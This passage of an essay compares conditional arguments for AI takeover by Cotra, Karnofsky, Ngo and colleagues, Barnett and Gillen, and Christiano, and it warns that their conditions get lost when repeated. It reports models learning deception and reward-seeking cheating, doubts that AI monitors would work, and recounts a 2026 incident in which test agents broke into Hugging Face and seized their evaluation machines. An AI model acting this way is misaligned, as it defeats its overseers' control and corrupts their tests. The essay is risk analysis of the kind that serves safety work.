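Ngo later weakened the conclusion. In the conference version of the paper, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) argue that AGI trained like today's most capable models "could" learn to act deceptively to get more reward. In a revision that adds evidence up to early 2025, they also say that such systems "could" learn goals that conflict with human interests, unless people make a substantial effort to prevent it.

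The new wording makes the claim much easier to support. Any experiment in which ordinary training produces a deceptive model is evidence that training can do this, while no single experiment could show that takeover is more likely than not. But "could" is compatible with a 1 percent risk as well as a 90 percent one, so readers can't tell from the claim how worried to be. To estimate the overall danger, they need a number like Cotra's, even if she had less evidence for it.

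The premise about "today's most capable models" also changes its meaning over time. In 2022 it would have suggested models trained to predict text and then trained on human feedback. By 2025 it also covered models trained heavily on problems with checkable answers. This keeps the paper relevant but makes the claim harder to test, because each revision is about a somewhat different kind of training. Cotra, by contrast, tied her premise to HFDT and listed the existing techniques she had in mind.

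### A stronger claim: countermeasures that aren't enough

By contrast, Barnett and Gillen expected catastrophe "even with significant countermeasures" in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (2024), a title inspired by Cotra's. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, but they spoke only for themselves.

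They first assume that the AI can carry out, or at least greatly speed up, scientific projects on the scale of curing cancer or building the first atomic bomb. Their benchmark is a thirtyfold speed-up of human research. An AI that achieved this would be doing about 97 percent of the work (1 − 1/30), and they think it could very likely do effectively all of it.

The argument then goes roughly as follows. Nobody knows the steps to a cure for cancer in advance, so people have to specify the task by its outcome. An AI that keeps getting past unforeseen obstacles to an outcome will act much as if that outcome were its goal. It must also learn new facts and skills as it works, so it will not stay the same system its developers tested. Developers shape it by rewarding outward behaviour, which many goals could produce. The AI will therefore probably end up with goals nobody intended.

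Cotra's main worry was that evaluators make mistakes, so dishonesty sometimes earns more reward. Barnett and Gillen think we would be in danger even if we knew exactly what to tell the AI to do, because training might not give it the goal we intended. If they are right, perfect evaluators would solve Magma's problem with rewards, but its model would still be dangerous.

They don't think people could simply contain such a model while it worked, because a large research project involves the equivalent of years of human labour and gives the AI many opportunities to do something catastrophic and irreversible. They doubt that AI-assisted research could be both safe and much faster than current research. They also argue that using other AI systems as monitors wouldn't make much difference, which conflicts with Karnofsky's hopes for checks and balances.

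Because they allow for countermeasures, their conclusion covers many more possible futures than Cotra's. They also have more to prove. Cotra can ignore an ingenious system of monitoring, since Magma doesn't use one, but Barnett and Gillen need a reason to think it would fail. They were fairly confident about most of their individual claims, but thought some sections probably contained mistakes, which might dramatically change the conclusions. If an argument has six steps and each has a 90 percent chance of being right given the earlier ones, the whole argument has a chance of only 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. (A mistake in one step wouldn't prove that AI is safe, since there might be another route to the same conclusion.)

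They dealt with this partly by making conditional claims themselves. A reader who rejects one step can read each later section as an argument about what would follow if its assumptions were true. For example, someone who doubts that AI will have unintended goals can still consider whether people could control an AI that had them.

Barnett and Gillen's remaining condition is vaguer than Cotra's. They deliberately don't speculate about what a fundamental advance would look like, except to suggest that it would probably involve moving away from purely behavioural training. If a company succeeded with a mixture of behavioural training, better monitoring and some ability to read its models' motives, they could say either that they had been wrong about countermeasures or that the company had made a fundamental advance. Cotra would find it harder to give a reply like the second, because she listed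 beforehand the measures she counted as basic.

| | Training | Safety effort | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | HFDT, scaled up | Basic measures only | Takeover is more likely than not |
| Karnofsky | HFDT, scaled up | Six months to two years of special measures | Takeover is a serious risk but not inevitable |
| Ngo and colleagues | Like today's most capable models | No substantial effort at prevention | Models could learn deception and misaligned goals |
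| Barnett and Gillen | Based on outward behaviour | Significant countermeasures, but no fundamental advances | Catastrophe is the default |

### How the conditions get lost

All these conclusions are easy to repeat without their conditions. In Cotra's title, "Without specific countermeasures" covers the assumption of naive safety effort, and "the easiest path to transformative AI" implies that HFDT works, but the title doesn't mention racing. Anyone who remembers only that this path "likely leads to AI takeover" will remember a forecast without its conditions.

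The word "default" causes similar trouble because it can mean either what happens if nobody intervenes or what we should expect to happen. The two can be very different if we expect people to intervene. Cotra called takeover the "best-guess default absent specific efforts to prevent it". Karnofsky plainly meant the first sense. He compared his approach to asking where a ship is pointed now, before asking where it will end up.

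That comparison comes from Karnofsky's *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (2022), a version of the argument for general readers. He names his premises and promises to relax them later. By "No countermeasures", he means that developers do nothing specifically about the dangers he describes. A reader who took the name to mean that they do nothing at all would miss Cotra's point that a company can work hard on safety and still lose control. Under his "Ambition" assumption, developers keep pushing for more autonomous and creative systems, and they succeed. Cotra treated the effort and its success separately.

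A 2022 analysis of Karnofsky's and Cotra's arguments changed the naive safety effort assumption more substantially. It describes Cotra's developers as taking fairly obvious safety steps as long as these don't add much to costs or delay the product. Cotra set no such limit. Her Magma uses established measures and stops when its model is fit for sale, but it might spend heavily on evaluators to get there. Even a cheap measure would go beyond naive effort if a company adopted it specifically because it feared a takeover. The revised version makes Magma sound unwilling to spend money on safety and suggests that a company willing to spend more would be safe.

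The same author pointed out that even if the leading developer tried hard to build safe AI, a rival country desperate to catch up might pay little or no attention to alignment. Magma at least wants an honest model. Some developers might therefore do less than the "naive safety effort" assumption describes, even though it sounds like a worst case.

People have mistaken a well-known climate scenario, RCP8.5, for a prediction. It is the highest of four pathways for greenhouse gas concentrations that researchers prepared for the climate assessment reports of 2013 and 2014. The number means that by 2100 human activity would be trapping an extra 8.5 watts of heat per square metre. The pathway assumes very high emissions and no policies to limit them. It was useful for studying the effects of severe warming, but many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", and readers took it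 for the expected future.

The comparison with Cotra's story is only partial. People mostly argue about whether emissions will ever be as high as RCP8.5 assumes, and researchers can check this against actual emissions every year. Once they assume a concentration of greenhouse gases, they can estimate the warming with well-tested physics. With Alex, people also disagree about what would follow from the assumptions, and nobody has an equivalent of a climate model to settle it. RCP8.5 also came with three milder pathways, so researchers could run the same models on all four and compare the temperatures. Karnofsky's version, in which Magma is better prepared, is somewhat like a milder pathway, but he could only judge informally how much safer it would be.

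### The warnings of late 2026

In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* collected recent warnings from three prominent people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would happen in 2027 after all. Christiano saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Cotra's warning was still conditional. She expected that if AI goes through a feedback loop of improving AI research, the resulting systems could quickly develop new weapons and "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict".

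In the 2022 story, Cotra assumed that Alex was able to defeat humanity and asked whether it would try. In her 2026 warning, she predicted that AI systems would have this ability, but didn't say whether they would start a conflict. The warning therefore makes one of her 2022 premises look more likely without adding to the case that takeover follows from it.

Mother Jones reports that Cotra agreed the discussion urgently needed "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Evidence about the pace of research is easier to interpret than evidence about models' intentions, but Anthropic had redacted much of what METR found. Cotra also noted in a post that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents, which is at least a small departure from the "racing forward" assumption.

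Christiano has made a claim much closer to Cotra's original one. In a series of lectures, he put the chance of an AI takeover at something like 50% if we built AI as fast and as easily as we could (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Those conditions roughly correspond to Cotra's assumptions of racing and naive effort. He hopes we will do better, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. His agreement with Cotra is not independent support for her argument, since he was the main influence on her views about alignment and is married to her.

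His condition began to change almost immediately. The introduction to the published lectures also puts the risk at perhaps as high as 50 percent "if we don't take significant additional precautions". This version leaves out speed. It also seems to assume that companies keep their current precautions, whereas building AI as easily as possible might mean dropping some of them.

Unlike Cotra in 2022, Christiano could point to models that had seriously misbehaved. He argues that current training produces models motivated to get high scores, that they increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly, much as Cotra had predicted of Magma's penalties. Christiano's most dramatic example is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and eventually took over the computers running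 their evaluation. METR investigated and thought the agents' main motive was to learn how the evaluation was scored.

Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. In his view, the main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and didn't aim to take over completely. By the end of Cotra's story, Alex does both.
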